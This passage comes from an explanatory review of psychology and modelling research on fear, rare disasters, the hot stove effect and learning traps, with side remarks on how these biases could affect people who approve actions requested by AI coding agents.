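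value of withdrawing = (1 − ω) × learned value of withdrawing + ω × expected punishment

value of any other action = (1 − ω) × learned value of that action

The weight ω runs from 0, where fear has no influence, to 1, where only fear matters. Suppose the main system assigns a value of 0.5 to going forward and 0.1 to withdrawing, and the fear system predicts a punishment of 0.8.

| Weight on fear | Value of going forward | Value of withdrawing |
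|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The agent will usually go forward when the weight is below a third and withdraw when it is above a third.

In the flexible version of the model, the weight on fear depends on how surprising recent results have been. After each step, the agent compares what happened with what it expected and updates a running average of the size of its errors. It multiplies that average by a constant to get the weight, up to a maximum of 1. With the constant of 6.5 used in the main simulation, an average error of 0.10 gives a weight of 0.65, and an average error of 0.02 gives 0.13. Fear therefore has the most influence while the agent is still learning how its surroundings work.

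Mahajan and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, each painful square subtracted 0.1, and one move in ten went sideways by accident. The agents learned across 1,000 attempts, and the researchers added up their pain and steps.

With a fixed weight of 0.5, agents suffered less pain than with a weight of 0.1 but needed more steps. With a fixed weight of 0.9, they were too fearful to pursue the goal effectively and did badly on both measures. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the 0.5 agents and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because the accidental moves kept leading to outcomes it hadn't predicted.

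A second simulation showed that constant fear can limit learning. A maze had a reward of 0.1 on one side and 1 on the other, but reaching the larger reward meant crossing painful squares that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. Agents without a fear system went to each side about equally often. Agents with a higher fixed weight on fear learned less about the value of the route to the larger reward.

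The researchers tuned the flexible agent's settings for each environment and, in the main test, compared it with only three fixed weights. They therefore claim only that some settings of the flexible system improve the balance between safety and speed. They also acknowledge that a single learning system that responds more strongly to punishment might behave similarly.

The simulated agents also became cautious only after they were punished, because they began with no expectation of punishment and no weight on fear. Caution learned this way would not protect against an irreversible first mistake. The weight on fear falls when nothing surprising happens, so fear could fade while a rare disaster was still possible.

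### Testing the model with electric shocks

Mahajan and colleagues looked for a flexible fear system in people by putting 28 volunteers in virtual reality with jellyfish of four colours. On each of 240 trials, a volunteer had about two seconds to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand away, and the wrong response often led to a painful electric shock.

For two of the jellyfish colours, the right response avoided a shock 80% of the time throughout the experiment. The right response was to touch one of these colours and avoid the other. For the other two colours, volunteers had a 50% chance of a shock in the first half whatever they did, and in the second half the right response avoided a shock 80% of the time. The researchers expected fear to make people pull away too often, especially while they could not control the outcome.

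Volunteers received 89 shocks on average. Random responses would have led to about 120, and even someone who knew the right response from the start would have received about 66. The volunteers clearly learned the task, but direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no significant effect of fear. One reason is that these measures could not distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one.

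The support for the theory comes from comparing four models fitted to the choices. The one with a flexible weight on fear fitted best, ahead of one with a fixed weight. The same was true when the models were fitted to reaction times as well. But the largest improvement came from adding a general tendency to touch or withdraw that did not depend on learned fear.

In the best model, the weight on fear fell during the experiment. Uncertainty also fell and never rose, because the two uncontrollable jellyfish became controllable halfway through. People's choices could therefore look much the same if they simply became less afraid with practice. Mahajan and colleagues note that a stricter test would include jellyfish that start out predictable and become less so. If the influence of fear depends on uncertainty, it should rise in that test.

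An overseer could apply a similar rule to an AI agent by setting tight limits at first and loosening them as the agent's results become more predictable. Neither the simulations nor the shock experiment tested whether overseers do this, or whether it would keep an agent safe.

### Differences between people

Anxiety seems to account for some of the differences in how people explore, but its effects depend on the kind of anxiety and the kind of exploration. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) reports two online studies with 985 people in total. Players chose between slot machines after learning whether each was "stable" or "fluctuating". A fluctuating machine's average payoff kept changing, so players had more to learn by trying it.

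People prone to bodily symptoms of anxiety, such as sweating and trembling, were less drawn to the more uncertain machine. Someone one standard deviation above average on these symptoms showed roughly half the usual preference in the first study and about three quarters of it in the second. Both results were only just statistically significant. People prone to worry showed no reliable difference.

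The more anxious players chose the machine with the better record more consistently than others did, so they were not simply more erratic. In the second study, their confidence ratings were also less sensitive to differences in uncertainty between the machines. They may have explored less partly because they did not notice how much they had left to learn, but the study could not confirm this.

Research on the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, suggests that anxiety might also involve too much exploration. The Weizmann Institute's *Avoiding Loss* (2025) describes recordings of individual brain cells in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. When patients risked losing points, they sometimes passed over the best option and kept looking for a way to avoid losses altogether. Cells in the amygdala also fired more erratically, which a model linked to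 greater sensitivity to uncertainty.

The researchers connect this restless searching to anxiety disorders. But the experiment compared gains with losses, and the institute's account includes no comparison of more and less anxious patients. The experiment's findings may also be compatible with those of Fan and colleagues, since a person could search erratically under losses and still avoid the options they would learn most from.

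A second part of the amygdala research found that people generalised too widely from losses. After learning that a tone signalled a loss, they mistook a wider range of similar tones for it than they did after learning that a tone signalled a gain. An overseer with the same tendency might respond to one harmful command by also banning harmless commands that look similar.

It can be hard to tell why one person is clearly more cautious than another. Shen and Dayan (2025) faced this problem with mice in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. They modelled data on 26 mice that found an unfamiliar but harmless object in a familiar arena. Every mouse at first approached the object cautiously, keeping its tail behind its body. Twelve "brave" mice and five "intermediate" ones later approached more confidently, while nine "timid"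 ones never did.

In the model, a mouse weighs what it might learn from the object against the chance that a predator will attack. It believes the danger rises the longer it stays, and it revises this belief after each uneventful visit. It also judges its options by CVaR, the average over a given share of the worst outcomes, and a smaller share makes it more cautious. The timid mice appeared to believe firmly that long visits were dangerous, so they made only short ones, which taught them little about whether longer visits were safe. The model predicts that even these mice would eventually gain confidence, but the experiment ended too soon to check.

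Shen and Dayan could not separate pessimistic beliefs from a focus on the worst outcomes, because a mouse that expected a lot of danger behaved much like one that expected less but gave the worst outcomes more weight. Differences in belief alone could explain all the behaviour equally well, but differences in that weight (CVaR) alone could not account for how the mice varied the length of their visits.

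### Different limits for the same agent

The same two causes of caution could lead overseers to set different limits. Suppose a coding agent asks permission to take an action that gains 10 points if it works and loses 100 if it fails. Three overseers review the request.

| Overseer | Expected failure rate | Basis for the decision | Value of the action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | Average outcome | 7.8 | Allow |
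| Ben | 2% | CVaR at 10% | −12 | Forbid |
| Cara | 10% | Average outcome | −1 | Forbid |

Ana and Ben agree about the facts but set different limits. Ben and Cara set the same limit for different reasons and would respond differently to new evidence. If tests convinced everyone that the failure rate was 1%, Cara would value the action at 8.9 and allow it, while Ben would value it at −1 and still forbid it.

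An employer can ask overseers what failure rate they expect and which outcomes they are counting, whereas Shen and Dayan had to infer what their mice believed. Questionnaires about anxiety would probably be less useful, because the effects in Fan and colleagues' studies were small and Witte and colleagues found that a person's directed exploration scores were only moderately consistent from one session to the next.

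## Why rare disasters lead people to explore too much

People tend to explore more than is good for them in games where most untried actions turn out fine, a few do serious harm, and play continues after a bad result. Practice does little to correct this. Many dangers have this structure, unlike the threshold experiments, in which one bad result ended the round and players were cautious.

### Description and experience

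A decision from description is based on stated probabilities, while a decision from experience is based on outcomes the person has experienced. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with a childhood vaccine. A parent who looks up the side effects reads that up to 1 in 1,000 children develop a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 have a seizure. A doctor knows the same figures but also remembers many patients who had neither reaction, and may worry less.

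The researchers compared the two kinds of decision by giving 100 students choices between pairs of options. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each one as often as they liked for free before making a single choice for real money.

In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. The difference reversed when the rare outcome was good. Offered a certain gain of 3 points or a 10% chance of gaining 32, 48% of the readers gambled, but only 20% of those who had pressed the buttons did. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

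People who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, while people who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap, and they call the second pattern underweighting of rare events. Underweighting describes what people choose, and they may still know that the rare event can happen.

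The same pattern appears when every button press counts. In a 2003 experiment by Barron and Erev, people chose between two unmarked buttons 200 or 400 times and saw the result each time. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) summarises four of the experiment's choice problems.

| Safe button | Risky button | Rare outcome of the risky button | Risky choices |
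|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | A large win | 28% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | A large loss | 60% |
| Win 9 | 90% chance of winning 10 | Winning nothing | 56% |
| Lose 9 | 90% chance of losing 10 | Losing nothing | 37% |

In all four problems, people chose the risky button more than half the time only when its rare outcome was the bad one. A general taste for risk cannot explain these figures, because people chose the risky button more often for losses than for gains in the top two problems, while the reverse was true in the bottom two.

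### A grid of unfamiliar keys

Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, tested whether the same bias affects exploration. In their first study, 20 students faced a grid of 144 unmarked keys and pressed one on each of 100 trials. A key paid or cost money the first time a student pressed it and always paid zero after that, so only new keys were a gamble. The students had to work out these rules from their results.

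Each student played two games, which differed only in what new keys paid, in Israeli shekels.

| Game | 90% of new keys | 10% of new keys | Average per new key | New keys chosen in last 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare Disasters | +1 | −10 | −0.1 | 69% |
| Rare Treasures | −1 | +10 | +0.1 | 31% |

By the end, students explored more than twice as often in Rare Disasters, where exploring lost money, as in Rare Treasures. Fifteen of the 20 students explored more in Rare Disasters, and two explored more in Rare Treasures. Before the last block, the average student had lost 0.32 shekels per new key in Rare Disasters and gained 0.08 in Rare Treasures, so the difference was not simply due to good luck in Rare Disasters. Exploration fell sharply over time in Rare Treasures but hardly at all in Rare Disasters.

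Careless errors would produce a different pattern. Someone who knew the best strategy but sometimes pressed the wrong key would explore too much in Rare Disasters and too little in Rare Treasures, but would still explore more in Rare Treasures than in Rare Disasters.

The mistake cost students an average of just a tenth of a shekel per new key, and only one randomly chosen trial counted towards their pay. Some of this may not have been exploration either, since a student who keeps pressing new keys because new keys have usually paid is partly exploiting a habit that seems to work.

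The second study removed the uncertainty by making every new key within a game pay the same amount. Another 20 students played four games with 120 keys. In the last 20 trials, they chose new keys 75% of the time when each paid 1 shekel, 44% when each paid nothing and 13% when each cost 1 shekel. People can therefore learn to mostly stop exploring when it reliably loses them money.

When new keys cost 10 shekels, the figure was 17%, which was not reliably different from the 13% when they cost 1 shekel, so the larger loss did not deter students more.

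In the third study, 40 students played ten games with randomly generated payoffs. In the most extreme version of Rare Disasters, a familiar key paid 9.5 points. A new key paid 10 points 95% of the time and took away 10 points the other 5%, for an average of 9. Students explored on 70% of trials, risking a result 19.5 points worse for an extra half point. In the most extreme version of Rare Treasures, exploring was better on average but usually disappointing, and students explored on only 37% of trials.

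In the second half of these games, students followed the better strategy 66% of the time when the usual result favoured it, but only 32% of the time when the usual result favoured the worse one.

### The arithmetic of small samples

Teodorescu and Erev attribute this excess exploration to people's reliance on small samples. A person recalls a few past results and picks whichever option did best in them, rather than averaging all past results. A small sample will often contain no rare events. If 10% of results are disasters, five results drawn at random have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none.

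| True disaster rate | No disaster in 5 results | No disaster in 20 results | No disaster in 50 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

In Rare Disasters, five results without a disaster average +1, more than the zero from a familiar key. One disaster among the five lowers the average to −1.2. Someone who recalls five random results before each choice will therefore explore 59% of the time, however long the game lasts. In Rare Treasures, the same person will explore only 41% of the time.

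This does not explain why students explored so much at the start of every game, even when new keys always cost money. Teodorescu and Erev's full model, the explorative sampler, therefore adds a second reason to explore. On some trials, people are just collecting information, which the model treats as pressing any key at random. The chance of this falls as the game goes on:

chance of collecting information on trial t = C^((t − 1) / T)

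T is the expected number of trials, and C is a personal tendency between 0 and 0.25. With C at 0.1 in a 100-trial game, the chance is 100% on the first trial, 32% halfway through and 10% at the end.

On the remaining trials, the person recalls a few results from new keys and the same number from familiar ones, and picks whichever kind has the higher average. The number recalled ranges from one to eight across people. If each number is equally common, this rule alone produces exploration on 64% of trials in Rare Disasters and 36% in Rare Treasures, close to the observed 69% and 31%.

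The researchers fit the model's settings to the first two studies and used the same settings to predict the third. The correlation between predicted and actual exploration across the ten games was 0.94. But a much simpler predictor, the chance that a new key would beat a familiar one, had a correlation of 0.96, although it did not predict the high exploration early on. The studies are strong evidence that people follow the usual result, but weaker evidence that they do so by sampling from memory.

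### Rival explanations

Some people may neglect a rare event because they have hardly ever seen it. In an experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This is likely to happen by chance. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times and a disaster has a 10% chance on each draw, about 392 of them will see one disaster or none, while about 323 will see three or more. Students who had seen a rare bad outcome less often than expected chose the gamble 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest.

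Barron and Yechiam's first experiment suggests that unrepresentative experience isn't the whole explanation, and that showing people more results wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. On each of 100 rounds, 24 students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. The average loss was the same for both. The students took the gamble 74% of the time, even though they saw the results of both options after every choice and the large loss came up on exactly 15 rounds for everyone.

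In the second half, the students also estimated the chance of the large loss before each round. Their estimates averaged 27%, but the rate they had seen was about 16%. At 27%, the gamble would lose 5.4 points on average, almost twice the certain loss. Yet they chose the gamble on 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the large loss but chose as if they underestimated it.

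Another possibility is recency, which means giving the latest results extra weight. Suppose someone expects a new key to pay 1 shekel and, after each result, moves that expectation a fifth of the way towards that result. A loss of 10 lowers the expectation to −1.2. If the person keeps seeing what new keys pay, four ordinary results make it positive again. If they stop looking, the low expectation can last, which is called the hot stove effect.

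Barron and Yechiam's students became more careful straight after a large loss, but they still chose the gamble 56% of the time, instead of 77%. Other evidence does not fit simple recency. *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* (Plonsky, Roth and Erev, 2021) describes a game in which one option usually gained players 2 points but had a 10% chance of losing them 19. Players chose it more often two rounds after the loss (78%) than two rounds after the usual win (72%). Some may have thought that another loss was unlikely so soon. Barron and Yechiam's students also rated a large loss as less likely just after one had happened.

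Memorable disasters have more influence, but apparently not enough to cancel the bias. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 241 students. They gambled 79% of the time when the rare bad outcome was the largest loss in the game, and 91% of the time when it was only a missed win. The first case involved losses and the second involved gains, so extremeness may not explain all of the difference. But rare good outcomes showed a similar effect, as students gambled more often when the rare outcome was the largest win in the game.

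The description-experience gap also occurs without rare events. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports two experiments in which both outcomes of a gamble were equally likely, and people still chose differently after reading the odds than after learning them from results.

The causes probably overlap. The bias remained in the experiments where people saw every result, which matters to an overseer hoping to remove it with better information.

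### Complacency outside the laboratory

Similar behaviour seems to occur with safety devices. Plonsky and colleagues (2021) recount that in the late 1990s most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a radio with a front panel they could detach to deter thieves. Within two weeks, most had stopped detaching it. They had theft in mind when they made the single decision to buy the radio, but detaching the panel was a small daily chore, and skipping it did no harm on almost every day.

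The same paper notes that workers often fail to use protective equipment unless a supervisor insists, even when they overestimate the danger. This resembles Barron and Yechiam's finding that people can overestimate a risk and still take it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people also had to repeat small precautions that rarely made a visible difference. *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a game for groups of four. In each of 60 rounds, a "reckless" choice earned 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.22 points. A "responsible" choice earned nothing, but carried a 2% chance of losing 60 points if anyone else in the group was reckless. Players saw all the odds, but not the words "reckless" and "responsible".

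Players made the responsible choice only 9% of the time. Once someone else was reckless, they had a good reason to join in, because being responsible then had a lower average payoff. But the rate was also 9% in another version, where an imagined alert app fully protected responsible players from everyone else's recklessness.

Experience cannot be the full explanation, because only 15% of players in the alert version made the responsible choice in the first round, before they had seen any results. These players had read the odds but did not act as if the rare loss were more likely than it was. The description-experience gap is a tendency, and how a task presents its odds also seems to matter.

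People also abandon real precautions for other reasons. *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* reports that people in British focus groups spoke of tiring of alerts, finding the rules inconsistent and distrusting the government. The laboratory games show that underweighting rare disasters can make people reckless even without those problems, but they don't show how much of the real behaviour it caused.

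### When more information makes people bolder

Employers usually respond to complacency by telling people more about the risk. Plonsky, Ayoub and Roth's *Underweighting of rare events in strategic games* (2025) describes a two-player game in which a full description of the odds stayed on the screen for all 60 rounds. One player could stay out and get nothing, or go in. Going in meant a certain loss of 5 points unless the other player cooperated, in which case it led to a lottery that paid 5 points 90% of the time and lost 100 otherwise. Both outcomes were worse on average than staying out.

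Players went in on 63% of rounds, and on 67% of the rounds immediately after they saw the lottery produce a loss of 100. Part of this was probably generosity, because going in also benefited the other player, and models based on small samples alone predicted that players would go in less often. But when the lottery had a rare win of 100 instead of a rare loss, players went in only 32% of the time.

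Reports of what has happened to other people can even make things worse. The psychologist Ben Newell describes an experiment (UNSW, 2015) in which people, mostly students, chose which of three villages to live in on each of 400 rounds. One village was safe but gave few points. Another had disasters in 10 of every 100 rounds, each hitting a small share of its homes. The third had a disaster in only 1 of every 100 rounds, but it hit many more homes, so the overall risk was the same as in the second. Everyone knew these odds in advance.

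Some players learned of a disaster only when it hit their own home, others when it hit any home in their village, and others when it hit any home in either risky village. The players with the most information took the most risks. They heard about more disasters, but they also saw many more rounds in which nothing happened. According to Newell, full information reinforced the lesson that "most of the time nothing bad happens in the risky areas".

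It is unclear from the account whether the extra risk-taking lowered the players' scores, so it may not have been a mistake. Although the experiment did not test the idea, Newell recommends reporting the total number of disasters over a long period, such as ten major floods in 50 years, rather than describing each as a one-in-50-year event.

*The day after the disaster*, by Liang, Rakow and colleagues, combined seven experiments of this type with 841 participants. A single large disaster was more likely to drive people out of a village than recurring small ones, although the overall risk was equal. A team that oversees an AI agent might similarly react strongly to one deleted database but tolerate frequent minor losses that add up to the same damage.

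### Frequent small penalties and rare large ones

If people respond mainly to the usual result, one remedy is to make careless behaviour slightly worse most of the time. Suppose one company fines workers $2 for half of their safety violations, and another fines them $20 for 5%. Both policies cost workers an average of $1 per violation. But a worker who recalls five past violations will remember at least one fine 97% of the time under the first policy and only 23% under the second.

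Roth and colleagues tested small, frequent penalties in two further versions of their pandemic game. Deducting 1.2 points for every reckless choice raised responsible choices from 9% to 85%. In the other version, reckless players lost 1.2 points 95% of the time and received a bonus of 24 points the other 5%. On average, this made recklessness slightly more profitable than it was without enforcement, but players still made the responsible choice 60% of the time. The frequent small losses changed players' behaviour, while the game's own rare penalty of 60 points had deterred hardly anyone.

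Small, frequent rewards may also work. Plonsky and colleagues' 2021 paper describes an Israeli nursing home that wanted employees to use a contact-tracing app. After appeals from management, about 19% used it on an average day. When the app also let them skip most of the queue at the entrance, the figure rose to about 74% and stayed high for the four weeks on record. This was a single workplace with no comparison group, but the rise was large and coincided with the change.

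Evidence from traffic enforcement is consistent with this. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) uses speed-camera records for more than a million cars. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third. Higher fines had little additional effect, so being caught seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine.

Research on workplaces is less consistent. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* cites studies in which high penalties made enforcement more effective and low ones did not, but also an American study that linked fewer deaths to inspections and consultations rather than to higher average penalties. Companies may weigh the cost of a penalty more carefully than drivers do, though the review does not show this.

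Penalties can also push people towards a worse option. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (2020), Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues gave people one safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky option. A moderate tax improved safety, but a high one reduced it. An approval process that is too slow could cause the same problem if engineers give the agent broader permissions so that it no longer has to ask.

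### An overseer after a long harmless run

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, or a person approving what someone else wanted to try, so applying them to overseers is an inference. But an overseer's situation does look similar to Rare Disasters. When a coding agent asks to run an unfamiliar command, approving it usually saves time compared with refusing, and only a few approvals lead to serious harm.

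Suppose each approval saves a minute of work, and a harmful command takes 1,000 minutes to put right. Approving is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 command in 1,000 is harmful. An overseer who has seen 200 harmless commands in a row can't yet conclude that the rate is that low. If 1 command in 100 were harmful, ten times the acceptable rate, 200 harmless commands in a row would still happen 13% of the time. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the overseer would need to see about 3,000 harmless commands in a row, all about as risky as the one awaiting approval.

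An overseer who relies on small samples would not make this calculation. If 1 command in 100 is harmful, the last five or so the overseer remembers will all be harmless about 95% of the time, so approving another will feel safe. The experiments suggest that such an overseer would approve too many commands even after reading accurate warnings, and that any caution after an incident might fade within a few uneventful requests. Approval records from coding agents could show whether this happens.

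Asking overseers how risky they think a command is may not reveal the problem. Ana, Ben and Cara, the three overseers in the earlier example, acted on the failure rates they reported, but the students in Barron and Yechiam's study often did not. An employer should therefore also compare the risks overseers report with the commands they approve.

Showing overseers every agent run in the company might make them bolder, as the fullest information did in the village experiment. A running total of harmful actions and near misses might work better, though this rests on Newell's untested advice. There is stronger evidence for making the careful choice the quickest one on an ordinary day. For example, the agent could try every unfamiliar command in a disposable copy of the system by default, and the overseer would have to fill in a short form to let it skip that step.

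## Why early bad results lead people to explore too little

In several of the experiments on rare disasters, people kept seeing results from the risky option, so good results soon followed each bad one and their caution faded. People who drop the option and stop seeing its results are prone to the hot stove effect, in which a mistaken low opinion lasts because nothing corrects it. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one.

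### How an unlucky start can last

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) argued that the effect could explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and novelty. Someone who overestimates an option keeps choosing it and gets results that correct the mistake, but someone who underestimates it stays away and never gets those results. Underestimates therefore last longer, even if both errors are equally common at first.

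Suppose an option gives 2 points 60% of the time and takes away 2 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.4 points per try. Each learner keeps a running total and drops the option for good once the total is negative. On the first try, 40% of learners lose and quit. Others win first, then lose twice in a row and quit. About half have quit by the third try and 57% by the seventh.

The share of learners who eventually quit, given unlimited tries, can be calculated from x, the chance of ever falling one loss below the starting point. A learner has a 0.4 chance of losing the first try and falling that one step immediately. They have a 0.6 chance of winning it, and must then fall two steps, which has a chance of x². So x = 0.4 + 0.6x².

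x = 0.4 + 0.6x², which gives x = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

(The equation's other solution, 1, does not apply, because the total tends to rise over time.) Two thirds of learners therefore abandon an option worth taking. If the option instead lost 60% of the time, every learner would eventually drop it, so the only lasting mistake is to abandon a good option.

### Learners who only cut back

People often respond to a bad start with an option by choosing it less often, rather than abandoning it. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that choosing it less often is enough to produce the bias.

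In his example, an option's true average is zero and its results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner looks at two results, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. A learner whose first two results average +1 ends up with an overall average of about 0.17, because the ten new results dilute the first two. A learner who starts at −1 ends up at about −0.67. Across all learners, the final average is −0.14, and 58.7% of them end up with an average below zero.

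The size of the bias in this example follows from a formula:

average error = −σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

Here k is the number of early results, h and l are the numbers of further results after a good or bad start, and σ is the standard deviation. The error is larger when results vary more. It disappears when h and l are equal, so a learner who decides in advance how many results to collect avoids it. It reverses if the learner collects more results after a bad start than after a good one.

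Denrell then considered Bayesian learners, who combine the results with what they knew beforehand and trust small samples less. When half of all options have a negative average, and the learners know this, 53.4% of them still conclude that their own option has a negative average. With noisier results, 57.7% do. The learners' beliefs are still correct on average because the pessimists have seen few results and their estimates tend to be only slightly negative, while the optimists have seen more and their estimates tend to be more strongly positive.

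An employer who was unlucky with two graduates of one university might therefore hire fewer of its graduates and keep underrating them, even without prejudice or faulty reasoning.

### The hot stove effect against small samples

These calculations show what happens to learners who cut back after bad results, but not how often people behave this way. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but Rich and Gureckis (2015) say in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that the effect of bad luck with a single option has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

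One reason may be that when bad outcomes are rare, people's reliance on small samples pushes them toward the risky option. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested the two tendencies against each other. On each of 400 trials, 42 students in Kyoto chose between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4 points, which is worth 3.2 on average. The gamble usually gives more, so someone who recalls only a few results should prefer it. But someone who gets a few zeros early on may stop choosing it.

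In an earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, people chose the gamble 63% of the time. Fujikawa's students chose it 48% of the time, and he concluded that the hot stove effect was about as important as the neglect of rare outcomes.

Individual students differed widely from the average. Eight of the 42 took the gamble at most 14 times in 400 trials, while five took it on more than 90% of trials. Two of the eight never tried it, so bad results cannot explain their choices. The comparison with Barron and Erev is also loose, because the students and laboratory were different.

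Fujikawa also noticed that, in earlier research, people neglected rare bad outcomes most clearly when they could see what the rejected option would have paid, or could sample the options separately from their real choices. The neglect was much less clear when they saw only the results of their own choices. This fits Barron and Yechiam's finding that students who saw the results of both options still favoured the gamble with a rare large loss. Whether people become too bold or too cautious may depend partly on whether they keep seeing the results of options they have turned down.

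### Learning traps

The hot stove effect requires bad luck, but people can also explore too little when each option's result never varies. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied learning traps, which are false beliefs that persist despite long experience because they stop people from trying the options that would correct them.

Players in their main task were beekeepers who met cartoon bees one at a time and chose whether to harvest honey or stay away. The bees varied in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Two of the features mattered, and one combination of them was dangerous, as in this example:

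| | Striped body | Spotted body |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs | Harmless | Harmless |
| Six legs | Dangerous | Harmless |

Participants gained 1 point for harvesting from a harmless bee and lost 3 for harvesting from a dangerous one. They lost no points by avoiding a bee. One group saw a result only when they harvested, while the other group also learned whether the bees they avoided were dangerous.

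A player stung by a six-legged striped bee might decide to avoid all six-legged bees. In a block of 16 bees, this player would avoid all four dangerous ones and earn 8 points, but would also avoid four harmless bees with six legs and spots. A player who used both leg count and pattern would earn 12. The player who avoids all six-legged bees is never stung again and sees no sign of a mistake.

In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021), fewer than 25% of the players who saw results only for the bees they harvested learned the correct rule. Most of the others used one feature. Most players who got full feedback learned the correct rule.

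Rich and Gureckis had run an earlier version with 101 people in 2015. Afterwards, players without full feedback estimated that 36% of bees were dangerous, while those with full feedback estimated 28%. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The true figure was 25%. The researchers also simulated a learner that saw just as few results, but for bees picked at random. It did not fall into the trap, which suggests that the problem is how the missed results are selected, rather than how many there are.

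The 2018 finding was replicated in 2021 and again in 2023. The 2023 study, *Choice-contingent feedback creates a learning trap* (Ostrowski, Bader and de Leeuw), repeated the first experiment and found a difference between the groups of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for Rich and Gureckis.

Some people avoid the trap. In *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024) tested a version with three features instead of four. By the end, 48% of the 75 players had learned the correct rule and 21% were using only one feature. Results from a model fitted to the players' choices suggested that those who concentrated on one feature early were more likely to fall into the trap.

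### Remedies that fail and remedies that help

Rich and Gureckis tried making each bee more distinctive, hiding features at random, and making the payoffs less predictable. Li and colleagues report that none of these changes helped players learn the correct rule. When fewer players used a single feature, the number who learned the correct rule also fell.

Warning people about a possible change does little for those who are already stuck. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) changed which bees were dangerous partway through the game. Of 21 players whose one-feature rule kept them away from the bees that had changed, 19 still used it at the end, and none noticed the change. In a second experiment, the researchers told players in advance that the rule might change once. The warning helped those who had learned the correct rule at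 first, but 93% of the players in the same kind of trap kept their old rule.

Full feedback only partly solves the problem. In the 2015 experiment, 40% of players who received it could name the two features that mattered, compared with 23% of the other players. Bordalo (2025), discussing the 2018 paper, pointed out that people can also form false beliefs when they have all the information they need.

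Making losses common seems to help more. Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs so that three quarters of the bees lost players 1 point and the rest earned them 3. Among players who saw results only for bees they approached, the odds of using the correct rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times higher than with the usual payoffs, and about 16 times higher in a second experiment. But only 27% of the players who faced frequent losses in the second experiment had learned the correct rule by the end. Most of the improvement came from players who abandoned the one-feature rule without finding the correct one.

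The researchers suggest that losses make people pay closer attention, but there may be a simpler explanation. With the usual payoffs, a one-feature rule makes players avoid good bees, so they never discover their mistake. When the payoffs are reversed, they discover it every time, because the same kind of rule makes them approach bad bees. Similarly, *Biased Preferences Through Exploitation* reports that people's early preference for one of two equally good options lasted when most results were positive, but not when most were negative.

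Young children are less likely than adults to stop exploring after early bad results. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, replaced the bees with patterned blocks that either won one sticker or lost two when placed on a machine. Adults played for stars worth a small bonus. In one study, 64 children and 45 adults also guessed what each of the first four blocks would do. Children and adults made similar guesses, but four- and five-year-olds tried about 76% of the blocks they expected to be bad, compared with about 29% for six- and seven-year-olds and 6% for adults. The children were also more likely to learn the correct rule.

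To check whether children reason differently from adults, Liquin and Gopnik chose which blocks a new group of participants saw. Some saw all four types, as a typical young child would, and others saw only three, as a typical adult would. Among adults, 43% of those who saw all four types learned the correct rule, compared with 6% of those who saw three. Among four- and five-year-olds, the figures were 59% and 16%. Which blocks people saw therefore seems to matter more than their age.

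Players can also benefit from information other than the results of their own choices. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study in which more players avoided the trap when they were frequently shown how their earnings compared with the best possible score. Hayes, Young and colleagues found in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* that watching another player's choices led some trapped players to try more bees and escape.

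### When giving up is sensible

Denrell and March found that learners who adapt more slowly or less precisely are less likely to reject good options, but more likely to persist with bad ones. Denrell also accepts that it makes no sense to keep trying something that early results show to be much worse than the alternatives.

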